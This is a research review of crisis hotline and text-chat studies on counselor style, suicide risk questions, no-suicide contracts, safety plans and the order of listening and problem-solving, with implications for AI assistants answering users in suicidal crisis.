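It is easy to take this study as a contest between listening and following a script. But volunteers at both centers had to assess every caller's risk, rate the urgency at the beginning and end, and try to reach a contract. The centers fixed these steps and part of their order. They left the wording, and everything said in between, to the volunteer. As Mishara and Daigle point out, even the most nondirective calls therefore contained direct questions and a direct suggestion. (Some calls ended too soon for the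 whole procedure, and only 508 of the 617 have both urgency ratings.)

The study can't show what would happen if an assistant stopped asking about suicide, because neither center tried that. Mishara and Daigle warned against using their results to argue for nondirective listening alone. They noted that suicide prevention centers usually teach helpers to be very directive when a caller is at high risk, for instance by telling the caller to put the means of suicide out of reach.

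With the required steps in place, calls went somewhat better when the volunteer was more accepting, asked fewer questions and gave less advice in the rest of the conversation. For an assistant, the finding applies to the text before and after a required question.

### Whether the style made the difference

Volunteers used whatever style came naturally to them, and nobody assigned callers to a style, so the comparison is open to confounding. This is especially true since helpers usually learn to be more directive with callers in greater danger. Mishara and Daigle checked whether outcomes varied with the volunteer's age, sex and experience, or with the caller's age, sex, previous attempts and psychiatric care, and found only small relationships. But they didn't adjust the comparison of styles for how much danger the caller was in at the start.

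Callers can also influence the style in more ordinary ways. Someone who answers in single words, for example, will get more questions than someone who talks freely. The statistical tests treated the 617 calls as independent, although they came from 263 people, so a few frequent callers whose mood lifted easily, or never lifted, could have swayed the results.

Volunteers rated the urgency of their own calls, so they were in effect grading themselves, and they recorded an increase in just two. In a later study of 1,206 calls to Quebec centers, described by Hoffberg and colleagues, urgency rose in 7.8%. That study used a different scale, so the comparison is rough, but volunteers may well be reluctant to record that a caller got worse while talking to them. Observers rated mood, which avoids this problem, but as with other silent monitors, the volunteer's manner could have influenced their impression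 of the caller.

Mood ratings stayed the same in 85% of calls and urgency ratings in 72%. The later Quebec study found no change in urgency in 76%. Calls lasted 15 minutes on average, and a five-point scale will miss slight relief, so some of these callers may have felt better than their ratings suggest. Even if style caused the whole difference in mood, switching 100 calls from directive to nondirective would produce a measured improvement in about six more of them.

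Hoffberg and colleagues graded the study at level 4, on a scale where randomized trials get level 1. Mishara and Daigle called it preliminary, and Mishara later monitored calls to US crisis lines in a larger study published in 2007. The Quebec result is a reason for developers to test more accepting replies, but it is too weak to justify a rule about how many questions an assistant may ask.

### The decline of the no-suicide contract

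One of the study's main outcomes, the no-suicide contract, has also lost much of its value. In its basic form, the contract is a spoken or written promise not to attempt suicide and to seek help instead. Clinicians introduced it in the 1970s partly as an assessment, asking patients to make the promise and taking hesitation or added conditions as a warning sign. Over time, many services began to treat the promise as if it offered protection.

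There is little evidence that no-suicide contracts work. *No-suicide contracts* cites a 2007 review that found no data supporting their effectiveness and some suggesting that they might cause harm. It adds that the American Psychiatric Association has warned against relying on them too heavily. According to *Safety Planning*, contracts could do harm because patients may hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?* reports strong opposition from nurses and service users, and raises the possibility that clinicians protect themselves by pressing patients into contracts. *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts* (Garbacka and Bzowska, 2024) accepts that contracts may work for some people but finds too little quantitative evidence to support them.

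The 72% and 61% in the Quebec study measure how often callers stayed on the line and agreed to something, which may be a sign of rapport. They should therefore not be read as rates of safety. The contracts did require more than a promise, and the researchers counted one as kept only if the caller had a follow-up contact with the center. The Sherbrooke center phoned callers back, while the Montreal center waited for them to call. An AI assistant that asks a user to promise to stay safe could encourage the same concealment, and usually nobody will phone the next day to check on them.

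Safety plans have largely replaced these contracts, although *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (2022) found that nurses still widely used them. *One Size Does Not Fit All* contrasts a patient's promise not to do something with a plan for what to do in a crisis. A user who has written down that she will go to her brother's flat when the evenings get bad has a specific step to take, which a promise would not give her.

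Safety plans have better support than contracts, but the evidence is uneven. *Suicide Safety Planning* reports that the Suicide Prevention Resource Center and the Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals, recommend safety plans as a standard of care. However, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* reports that clinicians seem to have adopted the plans because they believed they were effective, not because of empirical evidence, and that individual trials have had conflicting results. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) found that plans seemed to work better alongside follow-up calls and coordinated care than on their own.

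Quebec has kept a fixed procedure. The current guide for counselors, *Prévenir le suicide chez les personnes de 14 ans et plus* (Ministère de la Santé et des Services sociaux, 2024), promotes a single grid of seven criteria for estimating danger, by phone or in person. It describes the steps as flexible and leaves the decisions to the counselor's judgment. Counselors are to explore the seven criteria while helping the person regain hope, then agree with the person on actions that could sustain that hope. The guide also includes a safety plan.

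## The United States Lifeline studies, 2007 to 2025

Ten years after the Quebec study, Mishara and a larger team published results from 2,611 calls, four times as many. Silent monitors had listened to the calls at 14 centers in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, a US service older than the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988), which opened in January 2005. The researchers drew two models of good help, active listening and collaborative problem-solving, from earlier literature and surveys of crisis centers. According to *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), the two models described the help callers received, but centers varied greatly in what they did and how well they did it.

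A companion paper compared helpers' behavior with outcomes in 1,431 crisis calls. Calls tended to go better when the helper showed empathy and respect. They also tended to go better when the helper scored high on either of two broader scales, one for a supportive approach and good contact and the other for collaborative problem-solving. Active listening was not significantly linked to outcomes.

The researchers built the broader scales with factor analysis, which groups behaviors that tend to occur in the same calls and combines them into one score. For example, if helpers who reassure callers also tend to encourage them, both behaviors count toward the same scale, which the researchers then name. A helper with a low active listening score could therefore still be a good listener in the everyday sense.

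### Comparing the result with Quebec's

In Quebec, the less directive calls went somewhat better. The two studies mostly agree on warmth. The acceptance and approval in the less directive calls seem closer to the 2007 study's supportive approach than to its active listening. Reflection was more common in the less successful Quebec style, and neither study provides much evidence that repeating people's words back to them helps.

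The studies' findings on problem-solving seem to conflict, since it is hard to solve problems without questions and suggestions. Part of the reason may be that the studies measured different things. Quebec's directive group combined questions and advice with more rejection of the caller, while the US monitors rated whether the helper and caller worked on the problem together. A volunteer who issued orders could count as directive in Quebec but would presumably score low on collaboration in the US.

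The outcome measures differed too. Observers in Quebec rated how depressed the caller sounded. The US monitors also recorded whether callers became less confused and more decided about what to do next, as 52.3% did. Talking through next steps is likely to help with both, even if the caller remains just as sad.

Confounding could also affect both studies, because callers who are ready to work on a problem invite problem-solving from the helper and might have improved anyway. Determining how much of the disagreement between their results is real would require rating the same calls with both methods.

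### The questions helpers didn't ask

The US monitors also recorded whether helpers assessed the risk of suicide. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that helpers didn't ask about suicide in 723 of the 1,431 calls, or just over half. Suicidal thoughts came up with 474 callers, but in 46% of those calls the helper didn't ask about means. Helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had decided how, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already in progress. Helpers asked only 104 callers about past attempts.

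Many of these centers existed largely to prevent suicide, and their directors had told staff to carry out such assessments, but this was not enough to ensure that staff did so. The monitors heard 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was in progress. They knew of emergency services being sent in six of these calls, and in eight others the caller had a change of mind. In the remaining 19, they observed nothing that reduced the danger.

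Helpers can't rely on callers to bring up suicidal thoughts. In a separate project, Kalafat, Gould and colleagues followed up 801 of 1,617 callers whom eight centers had classed as nonsuicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, but only 27 said they had told the helper. A direct question might have prompted the other 25 to disclose them. The 27 had apparently told the helper and were still classed as nonsuicidal, and a required question would not fix that. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) reports that nearly 12% of those interviewed said they had suicidal thoughts either when they called or afterward.

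*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), from the same project, covers 1,085 suicidal callers, 380 of whom gave a follow-up interview within about three weeks. The best predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behavior was how strongly the caller intended to die at the end of the call. A helper who asks about the caller's mood but never about suicide can't know how strong that intent is.

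Joiner and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which asking young people about suicide did not make them more distressed or more suicidal, even if they were already at raised risk. This is better evidence than there is for the common fear that asking will plant the idea, although screening young people differs from questioning a caller in the middle of a crisis.

In the crisis-line research, the strongest case for a required step is for asking callers whether they are in danger. Trained helpers who meant to ask often didn't, some callers in danger didn't mention it until someone asked, and the answer can change what the helper should do immediately. These studies support asking as a way to find danger, but they don't show that it makes callers feel better.

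### What the Lifeline required, and what changed

The Lifeline adopted its risk assessment standards in January 2007. The standards require counselors to ask every caller about suicide. They recommend at least three opening questions, about current suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts in the past two months, and past suicide attempts. The second and third let a caller who isn't ready to discuss tonight start by talking about the past. If a caller answers yes to any of them, the counselor can go on to a full assessment of desire, intent, capability and buffers.

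The standards also explain how to combine desire, intent, capability and buffers. Suicidal desire on its own is common among callers and doesn't signal high risk. When desire, intent and capability are all present, the risk is high regardless of the buffers. When desire is combined with only one of the other two, the risk depends largely on the buffers. An assistant that treated every mention of suicidal thoughts as an emergency would ignore most of this framework.

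Joiner and colleagues let counselors decide how to cover the list, rather than requiring them to go through it in a "rote, survey-like manner". They also wrote that assigning a level of risk shouldn't take precedence over empathic contact, and suggested asking callers to rate their own risk, since people's own ratings may be more accurate than a clinician's. The framework draws on research, but nobody had tested it as a whole when the Lifeline adopted it.

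988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) now also recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat or text conversation. This is because if an attempt is in progress, the counselor needs to deal with it before anything else.

In 2014, seven years after the standards took effect, RAND, a US research institute, sent two raters to ten California hotlines. They listened to 241 calls, and the counselors knew that someone might be listening. Acosta, Whitley and colleagues (2017) report in *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* that counselors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent thoughts and 21% about past attempts. Counselors could reasonably skip the question about recent thoughts when a caller reported current ones, but only 21% of callers were thinking about suicide, so this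 explains little of the shortfall.

The 69% is higher than the share in Mishara's calls, but the centers and the mix of callers were different, and some of the ten hotlines didn't belong to the Lifeline. According to a summary in slides published by the National Academies, counselors at Lifeline centers were more likely than those at nonmember centers to ask all three questions, and their callers were more likely to become less distressed. Lifeline centers may also have differed in their training, staffing and supervision, so the comparison doesn't show that the questions relieved distress.

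Centers varied widely in how consistently they asked callers about suicide. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* reports that the share of callers at risk of suicide also varied, from 3% at one center to 57% at another. Some of that variation is due to chance. If the true rate were 21% everywhere, with about 24 calls per center, most centers would fall between 4% and 38%, so chance is unlikely to account for the 57%. A center that rarely asks may also appear to have few suicidal callers. Callers don't choose which center answers, so whether they were asked depended partly on where their call was routed.

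### A randomized test of counselor training

None of this research could show what happens when a service tells its counselors to behave differently. In 2013, Gould and colleagues published a study that came closer, the first national randomized trial of crisis-line training. It tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day workshop sold by the company LivingWorks. ASIST teaches counselors to notice "invitations", or hints that a person is thinking about suicide, and to ask about suicide directly. Counselors then listen to the caller's reasons for living and dying and agree with the caller on a plan for staying safe. Much of the practice in the workshop is role-play.

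The Lifeline was about to introduce ASIST across its network, so the researchers could randomly assign when each center would get it. According to the grant record on Grantome, they assigned 18 centers to three training dates, six to each, and 17 appear in the published results. Two people from each center took a five-day course and then trained their colleagues. Silent monitors listened to calls before and after the training, without knowing which center a call came from or whether the counselor had taken the workshop.

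Every center eventually received the training, and those still waiting for it served as the comparison group. If callers had become calmer everywhere in 2009 for a reason unrelated to the training, the change would also have appeared among callers to the waiting centers.

The monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal callers. By the end of the call, those who spoke with ASIST-trained counselors seemed less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful than those who spoke with other counselors. The trained counselors kept callers on the line longer. They were more likely to connect a caller's hints with suicidal thoughts and to explore the caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying. They also talked more about informal sources of support, such as friends and relatives.

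The Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC), in *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), notes that trained counselors didn't carry out fuller risk assessments than untrained ones. They were no more likely to ask about current plans or past attempts, and both groups left out such questions too often. The monitors also did not find that trained counselors showed more empathy, built better rapport or gave callers more room to talk about their feelings.

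One explanation for the result on risk questions, which LivingWorks (2016) quotes from the trial, is that the centers' routine training already overlapped considerably with ASIST. But both groups were still missing the questions, so the routine training had not solved the problem. Solving it may take a prompt during the call or a supervisor who checks afterward.

The trial is the best evidence here that training counselors can improve callers' short-term outcomes, but it doesn't show which part of the course helped. Callers' mood might have improved because counselors explored reasons for living with them, or because longer calls gave them more time to calm down. The monitors didn't know which counselors had been trained, but a caller who has just spent five minutes talking about her daughter will probably sound more hopeful to them, however she feels after hanging up. And although the trial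 included 1,507 calls, it randomized only 17 centers, so a few unusual centers could have affected the comparison.

The researchers also videotaped the trainers and later compared their teaching with the calls. Most trainers covered at least two-thirds of the material, but raters judged only 18% of the observed teaching to be solidly capable. Counselors whose trainers taught more skillfully asked more about past suicidal thoughts and current plans. Following the manual closely had fewer benefits. In the final role-play, it was associated with less discussion of past attempts and more of the counselor behaviors that monitors rated negatively, though those behaviors were rare. The researchers compared many pairs of measures, so some of these links could be due to chance.

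### What suicidal callers thought of their calls

Monitors hear only the call, but Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 Lifeline centers an average of 13 days afterward. The calls took place between April 2020 and August 2021, before the service became 988. Nearly 98% of callers said the call had helped them, including 71.7% who said it had helped a lot. When asked about suicide specifically, 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, either "a lot" (69.6%) or "a little" (18.5%). Nobody said it had made things worse in that respect.

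These answers are good evidence that most interviewees valued their calls, but the 88.1% isn't a count of deaths prevented. When asked how likely they had been to act on their suicidal thoughts, 111 callers said "not at all likely". Only 44 callers said the question about stopping them didn't apply because they had not been at risk of acting. Even if all 44 were among those 111, more than 50 people who had been "not at all likely" to act also said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. They may have meant that it kept their distress from getting worse.

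The form of the question also affects the results. In the 2007 follow-up of suicidal callers, interviewers asked an open question about what had been helpful, and only 11.6% volunteered that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. The services and years differ, but a direct question with ready-made answers probably accounts for much of the gap. The same kind of question can inflate results in user surveys about AI assistants.

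Counselors approached 1,169 callers, and 900 agreed to let the researchers contact them. The researchers randomly selected 642 of these within centers and found 22 ineligible, mostly because they denied having been suicidal. They interviewed 437 of the remaining 620, or 70.5% (the paper gives 71.3%). Multiplying the consent and interview rates gives an effective response rate of about 54%, which is high for this field.

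Counselors asked callers to take part in the interviews only at the end of the call, so people who hung up early were never asked. Counselors also didn't ask callers who needed emergency services, and they may have favored callers who seemed grateful. The interviews therefore underrepresented the callers who were most likely to be unhappy with their calls.

The interviewers also asked callers to rate what the counselor had done on three scales. The first covered connection, such as empathizing and taking time to listen. The second covered collaborative problem-solving, including whether the counselor treated the caller as a partner. The third covered safety, including exploring suicidal thoughts and finding reasons for living. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional point on a scale.

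| Caller's rating of the counselor | Call helped "a lot" | Call stopped them "a lot" | Suicidal thoughts since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety assessment and management | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.87 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the answer becomes more likely as the rating rises. For a caller with an even chance of saying the call helped "a lot" rather than "a little", a one-point higher rating for problem-solving multiplies those odds by 1.73, which raises the chance from 50% to 63%. All nine figures are statistically significant.

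Connection has the largest odds ratios for both of the callers' opinions of the call, but this doesn't show that connection matters most. Callers gave such high marks that the researchers merged the lower scores, which left four levels for connection and eight for each of the other ratings. One step in connection therefore covers more of its scale than one step in the others.

A more serious problem is that the same person rated both the counselor and the call. A grateful caller may give top marks for everything, including things the counselor barely did. Gould and colleagues point out that high ratings were also associated with fewer suicidal thoughts since the call, which is harder to explain as politeness. But someone who has had a better two weeks may also remember the counselor more kindly.

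Severity could also contribute to the link. Suicidal thoughts returned in 51.6% of callers who had been "extremely likely" to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had been "not at all likely". Gould and colleagues chose not to adjust for severity, arguing that counselors try to change the caller's risk, so adjusting might hide some of their effect. But the call can't have caused the risk that was present before the counselor spoke, so that initial risk could confound the comparison. If callers in the worst state also found it harder to connect with anyone, connection would appear more protective than it was.

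About two-thirds of callers remembered making a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again. Of these, 73.4% said the call had stopped them "a lot", compared with 57.1% of those without such a plan. The plan was not significantly linked to whether suicidal thoughts returned. About half the callers received a referral to mental health services, but referrals were not significantly linked to any of the three outcomes. This is a reason not to judge a reply by whether it contains a referral, although the interviews took place too early to show what treatment might achieve.

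Most callers found these conversations valuable, but 40.8% of callers overall had already had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview. The figure in the 2007 follow-up was 43.2%.

### Emergency services without consent

Some of the callers missing from those interviews were people to whom counselors had sent an ambulance or the police. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied decisions to send emergency services at eight centers in 2012. In the study, 132 counselors filled in a form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk of suicide, covering 491 calls in total.

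In 24.6% of these calls, the counselor sent emergency services without the caller's consent. In 19.1%, the caller agreed to the dispatch (two calls fall into both groups). The counselor and caller agreed on at least one step in 76.4% of calls, most often something the caller would do right away to reduce the danger. In 39.1%, the counselor judged that the risk had fallen enough by the end of the call to make a rescue unnecessary.

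The 24.6% applies only to calls that counselors considered the most dangerous. Counselors have historically used emergency services in less than 2% of all calls to the service, according to the *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988.

An attempt was in progress in 99 of the 491 calls. Emergency services went out in 76.8% of those, and counselors recorded at least one of the interventions on the form in all but two. In the 2007 follow-up study, centers had started a rescue for 37.9% of callers who had just taken some action to kill themselves. Between the two studies, the Lifeline responded to such findings with a policy on imminent risk. Under this policy, counselors should seek the caller's cooperation, use the least invasive step that will keep the person alive, and send help without consent only as a last resort. The contrast suggests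 that a specific rule may change practice where general guidance had not, but the centers differed and the 2012 counselors were reporting on themselves.

Counselors applied the same rule quite differently. Volunteers took some step without the caller's consent in 42.7% of their calls and paid staff in 23.7%, a difference that remained after adjusting for differences between centers. Counselors who spent more hours a week on the phones took such steps less often. ASIST training made no clear difference. Volunteers may have felt less able to negotiate, or had fewer alternatives to offer.

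Callers' engagement mattered more. Counselors took a step without consent in 18.2% of calls when they rated the caller as well engaged, compared with 53.7% when they rated engagement as low. Building a connection may therefore spare some people an unwanted visit from the police. But a caller who will barely speak leaves the counselor with few other options, and counselors rated engagement after deciding what to do. *Third‐party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022) reports that counselors contacted emergency services in 58.1% of calls from worried friends or relatives.

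Gould and colleagues recorded what counselors did but not what happened to callers afterward, so we can't tell from their data how many lives these visits saved or how many people decided never to call again. The Lifeline warns in its policy that an involuntary rescue can be traumatic and stigmatizing and may discourage people from seeking help. Vibrant acknowledges that Americans still worry about the police becoming involved. CrisisCrowd, which surveyed crisis counselors in 2023, recommended that centers agree on when to call 911, the US emergency number, and tell the public what to expect. Until people know what to expect, some of those in danger have a reason to deny suicidal thoughts when a counselor asks.

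## Crisis chats that move from listening to problem-solving

The Quebec study gave some support to an accepting, less directive style, and the 2007 US study gave some to collaborative problem-solving. Both studies rated each call as a whole, so a counselor who listened first and made plans afterward could get the same score as one who did the reverse. In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) suggested that each style might help at a different point in the conversation. They studied online chats to see whether the course of a conversation was linked to its outcome.

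### Coding 269 chats turn by turn

The chats came from a crisis center in British Columbia, Canada. All the clients were adults who said they were suicidal and were using the center for the first time. Each chat lasted at least 30 minutes, and the chats averaged 31 turns.

Coders put each of the counselor's statements and questions into one of 21 categories, which the researchers grouped into active listening and collaborative problem-solving. Listening included restating, reassuring and reflecting feelings, while problem-solving included closed questions, information and direct guidance. A turn with two reflections and one closed question would score 67% listening and 33% problem-solving. A yes-or-no question about suicide counts as problem-solving, so a chat that begins with mostly listening can still include that question early.

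Two coders also independently judged the outcome of each chat and agreed on 95% of the chats. They classed 202 as resolved, for instance because the client had become clearly less suicidal or distressed. They classed the other 67 as unresolved because the client turned down a referral, said the chat hadn't helped, left despite the counselor's protests, or clearly hadn't improved. The study excluded chats that fit neither description.

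### The growth-curve model

Cox and colleagues used a growth-curve model with two levels. The first level draws a straight line through the turns of each chat, with an average amount of listening and a slope. The second level lets these averages and slopes differ from chat to chat, and estimates how much of the difference goes with the outcome:

listening in a turn = chat's average + chat's slope × (turn number − middle turn) + remainder

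chat's average = 63.0 + 4.3 × U + chat's own deviation

chat's slope = −0.97 + 0.24 × U + chat's own deviation

U is 0 for a resolved chat and 1 for an unresolved one, and listening is a percentage. (The paper prints 0.24 as 2.41, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since 2.41 would make listening rise steeply in unresolved chats.)

Before the researchers added time or outcome to the model, 94% of the variation in style was between turns of the same chat and only 6% was between chats. A single score for a whole chat therefore hides most of the variation. But the 94% figure would be high even if counselors mixed the two styles at random, because a turn with only one statement has to score 0% or 100%. Adding the straight-line trend reduced the variation within chats by only about 11%.

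Listening made up a similar share of resolved chats (63%) and unresolved ones (67%), but the share changed at different rates over the course of the chat. In resolved chats, it fell by 0.97 percentage points per turn. In a resolved chat of 31 turns, it would fall from about 78% at the first turn to about 48% at the last.

| Listening in a 31-turn chat | Turn 1 | Turn 16 | Turn 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
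| Resolved | 78% | 63% | 48% |
| Unresolved | 78% | 67% | 56% |

The chats start out alike but differ by eight points at the end. Even in resolved chats, problem-solving becomes more common than listening only around turn 30, and counselors are still listening about half the time at the end.

### The late turn back toward listening

Cox and colleagues also fitted a curve to each group, because a straight line can't show a change of direction. In resolved chats, listening began at about 88% and fell to 8.7% by the end of the curve, with the decline slowing in the middle and then speeding up. In unresolved chats, listening began at about 84% and fell more slowly. It reached a low of 39.7% at turn 60, then rose to 46%.

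That late rise is weak evidence that counselors went back to listening. Unresolved chats averaged 29.6 turns, with a standard deviation of 14.4, so probably only a few of the 67 reached turn 60. The curve for these chats was also a parabola, and a parabola whose fall slows must eventually rise. A slowing decline over the first 40 turns could produce the rise at turn 60 even if no counselor went back to listening. Cox and colleagues describe a return to "primarily" active listening, but 46% is less than half. The slower move toward problem-solving is better supported because it draws on all the unresolved chats.

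### Does the order help, or does progress set the order?

Cox and colleagues mainly interpret their results as a sign that listening before problem-solving helps. They draw on laboratory research indicating that very distressed people first need comfort and understanding, and can use suggestions or a new perspective on the problem once they are calmer and trust the listener. On this view, counselors in unresolved chats may have started problem-solving before building a relationship, then noticed the strain and tried to repair it by listening.

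The same pattern could arise even if the order had no effect. A client who is feeling better can talk about what to do next, so the counselor moves on to planning. If a client rejects each suggestion and says nothing will change, a sensible counselor will stop making suggestions and listen. When a client leaves abruptly, the chat ends before the planning that usually comes last, and the coders would count it as unresolved.

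Cox and colleagues acknowledge that clients influence the course of a chat. A later study by Cox and others, summarized in Palo Alto University's *The Therapeutic Bond in Suicidal Crisis*, suggests one way this happens. Across 354 text-based sessions, clients with a stronger desire to die tended to form weaker early bonds with the counselor, and weaker early bonds were associated with less growth in the bond and worse outcomes. A stronger wish to die could therefore both delay planning and make a good outcome less likely.

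A randomized experiment could separate the two explanations. Once the counselor had asked about suicide and dealt with any immediate danger, software would randomly assign them either to keep listening for the next ten turns or to start discussing next steps. The two groups of clients would, on average, be equally ready for problem-solving, so a difference in how they fared would be due to the instruction. In a third group, counselors would decide for themselves when to discuss next steps, which would test whether their judgment works better than either rule. To test returning to listening, the software could wait until a client had rejected two suggestions, then randomly prompt the counselor to listen or to try a third.

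A cheaper option is to compare counselors who usually move to problem-solving early with those who usually wait, measuring their habits in one set of conversations and their outcomes in another, as Zhang and colleagues did. Cox and colleagues couldn't do this because their model didn't account for which counselor handled each chat, though they recommend adding this.

### What more successful counselors did at Crisis Text Line

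An earlier study, *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016), did compare counselors, using 80,885 conversations from roughly the first year of Crisis Text Line's data, November 2013 to November 2014. Afterward the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse, and it got answers for 15,555 of the conversations (19.2%). Among the 113 counselors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, the study compared the 40 with the highest success rates, meaning the share of texters who felt better, with the 40 with the lowest. The rates ranged from 66.3% to 85.5% in the top group and from 42.1% to 58.6% in the bottom group.

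To measure adaptability, the researchers split each conversation into five equal parts. For each part, they compared the words counselors used in conversations that ended well with the words they used in those that didn't, giving more weight to distinctive words. At the start, the two vocabularies were similar for both more and less successful counselors. They then drifted apart, much further among the more successful ones. Althoff and colleagues take this as a sign that these counselors noticed when a conversation was going badly and changed their approach. But the measure shows only that their language changed, and some of that change may reflect what the texter was talking about.

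The clearest evidence on scripted wording comes from counselors' replies to very similar opening messages. The more successful counselors wrote longer replies (15.8 words against 11.8). They more often checked their understanding with phrases such as "that sounds like" (12.6% of replies against 4.1%) and more often asked about suicide at that stage (13.5% against 10.3%). Yet their replies were less similar to the other replies in the data. They seem to have used these techniques more reliably while adapting their wording to each texter.

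Althoff and colleagues tracked how conversations progressed using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen stage from the words in each message. It divided conversations into introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. In conversations of 40 to 60 messages, the more successful counselors got through presenting the problem sooner and spent more of the conversation solving it. But the researchers allowed the model to move only forward through the stages. It couldn't detect a return from problem-solving to listening, so the results don't show whether going back helps.

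Luck also affects who counts as successful. A counselor whose texters feel better 60% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 75% over 16 rated conversations, which is enough to be placed in either group. The two groups faced a similar mix of problems, but the more successful counselors' texters wrote slightly longer opening messages. Longer openings were associated with better outcomes regardless of who replied.

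When Zhang and colleagues repeated this general approach on later data, they found that it overstated several links between counselors' habits and their results, because it measured both in the same conversations. For example, counselors with longer conversations seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close, mainly because a conversation is short when the texter stops replying. Zhang and colleagues didn't recheck how fast counselors moved through the stages. The two studies' findings on echoing also differ. In the 2016 data, the more successful counselors' first replies resembled the texter's message less, while Zhang and colleagues found that counselors who generally echoed texters more got better ratings.

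### Looking back and moving forward

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measured the balance between responding to what a texter has said and moving the conversation on. They inferred which of these a message does from what usually comes before and after similar messages. "Sounds frustrating" counts as responding because it follows a narrow range of complaints. Asking whether the texter has confided in anyone moves the conversation on, since the question draws a narrow range of answers, such as a sister or a friend.

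Counselors' messages became more forward-looking as conversations went on. Crisis Text Line trains counselors to do this, so the pattern isn't evidence that texters need that order. The roughly 30% of conversations that included a risk assessment began with more forward-looking messages, because counselors learn to ask potentially suicidal texters about their risk immediately.

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that texters were more likely to call a conversation helpful if the counselor's messages responded more to what they had already said. This is in tension with the 2016 finding that better counselors spend more time on solutions, and with the slightly lower share of listening in the resolved Canadian chats. But the studies measured different outcomes, and a texter can find a conversation helpful without feeling better or resolving anything. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also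 found that in the longest conversations, counselors responded less to what texters had said and did less to move the conversation forward. The service's staff suggested that texters who don't feel heard may keep returning to the same concerns. If so, moving to problem-solving too early can make a conversation longer.

### Distress words over the course of a chat

In *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*, Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025) counted words that signal distress or suicidality to study how people's distress changes during a chat. They took 6,618 chats from April to June 2023 in which the person seeking help had sent at least ten messages, and split each into thirds. Crisis workers, researchers and people with experience of crisis had helped to compile the word lists.

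| Average words per chat | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 3.64 | 2.73 | 1.70 |
| Suicidality | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.08 |

Distress words fell by about half, a large effect (d = 0.79). Suicidality words fell by 44% (d = 0.49), mostly in the last third of the chat. Measuring word use avoids low survey response because it covers everyone whose chat was long enough.

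Fewer distress words don't necessarily mean less distress. Somebody discussing whom to phone tomorrow will use fewer of them than somebody explaining what went wrong, even if both feel equally bad. The word counts also ignore context, so "I don't want to die" adds to the suicidality total. So do "plan" and "safe", which are likely to come up when a counselor helps someone stay safe. Words for positive emotion also declined slightly. Mazzer and colleagues present the work as a test of whether the method is feasible. They didn't analyze the counselors' messages, so the results are compatible with listening first and planning later but can't show that this order caused the decline in distress words.

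Averages also obscure large differences between conversations. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* sorted 6,207 sessions by how the emotional tone of the person's messages changed. Tone improved steadily in 18.9% of sessions, deteriorated in 18.0%, and dipped and then recovered in the remaining 63.1%. A counselor who treated every dip as a sign of failure would often change approach just before the person began to feel better.

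### Whether the order can be a rule

Some services teach a fixed order. Vera House's *volunteer hub web chat training tool* has volunteers explore the situation and check for danger, then identify a goal, then find next steps. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* describes an AI system with a stricter sequence. The system soothes the user, builds trust, clarifies the cause of the crisis, seeks solutions and then obtains a commitment. It can therefore offer breathing exercises before asking what triggered the suicidal thoughts. The closing commitment resembles the no-suicide contracts that many services have abandoned.

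The evidence supports a looser rule for an AI assistant. Trying to understand the problem before offering solutions is a reasonable default, but no study here identifies a turn at which listening should stop. The person's replies are a better guide than a count of messages. A developer can still require an early question about suicide when there are signs of risk, since its purpose is to find danger.

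Suppose a user has failed his exams and can't face his parents. The assistant has asked about suicide, and he has said he isn't considering it. The assistant then says that he seems to dread his father's reaction most. If he answers, "Yes, exactly, what do I even say to him?", he has asked for help with the problem and the assistant should give it. If he answers, "You don't get it", a list of suggestions would be premature, and the assistant should ask what it has misunderstood. A fixed rule, such as requiring three more listening replies or a plan by the next message, would fail him in one of these cases.

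A rule can include such cues and still be specific enough to follow. Cox and colleagues suggest giving new counselors fairly clear decision rules and teaching them to be more flexible as they gain experience. The later study, summarized by Palo Alto University, recommends that clinicians practice with semistructured interviews, which remind them what to cover, but warns against treating these as definitive scripts.

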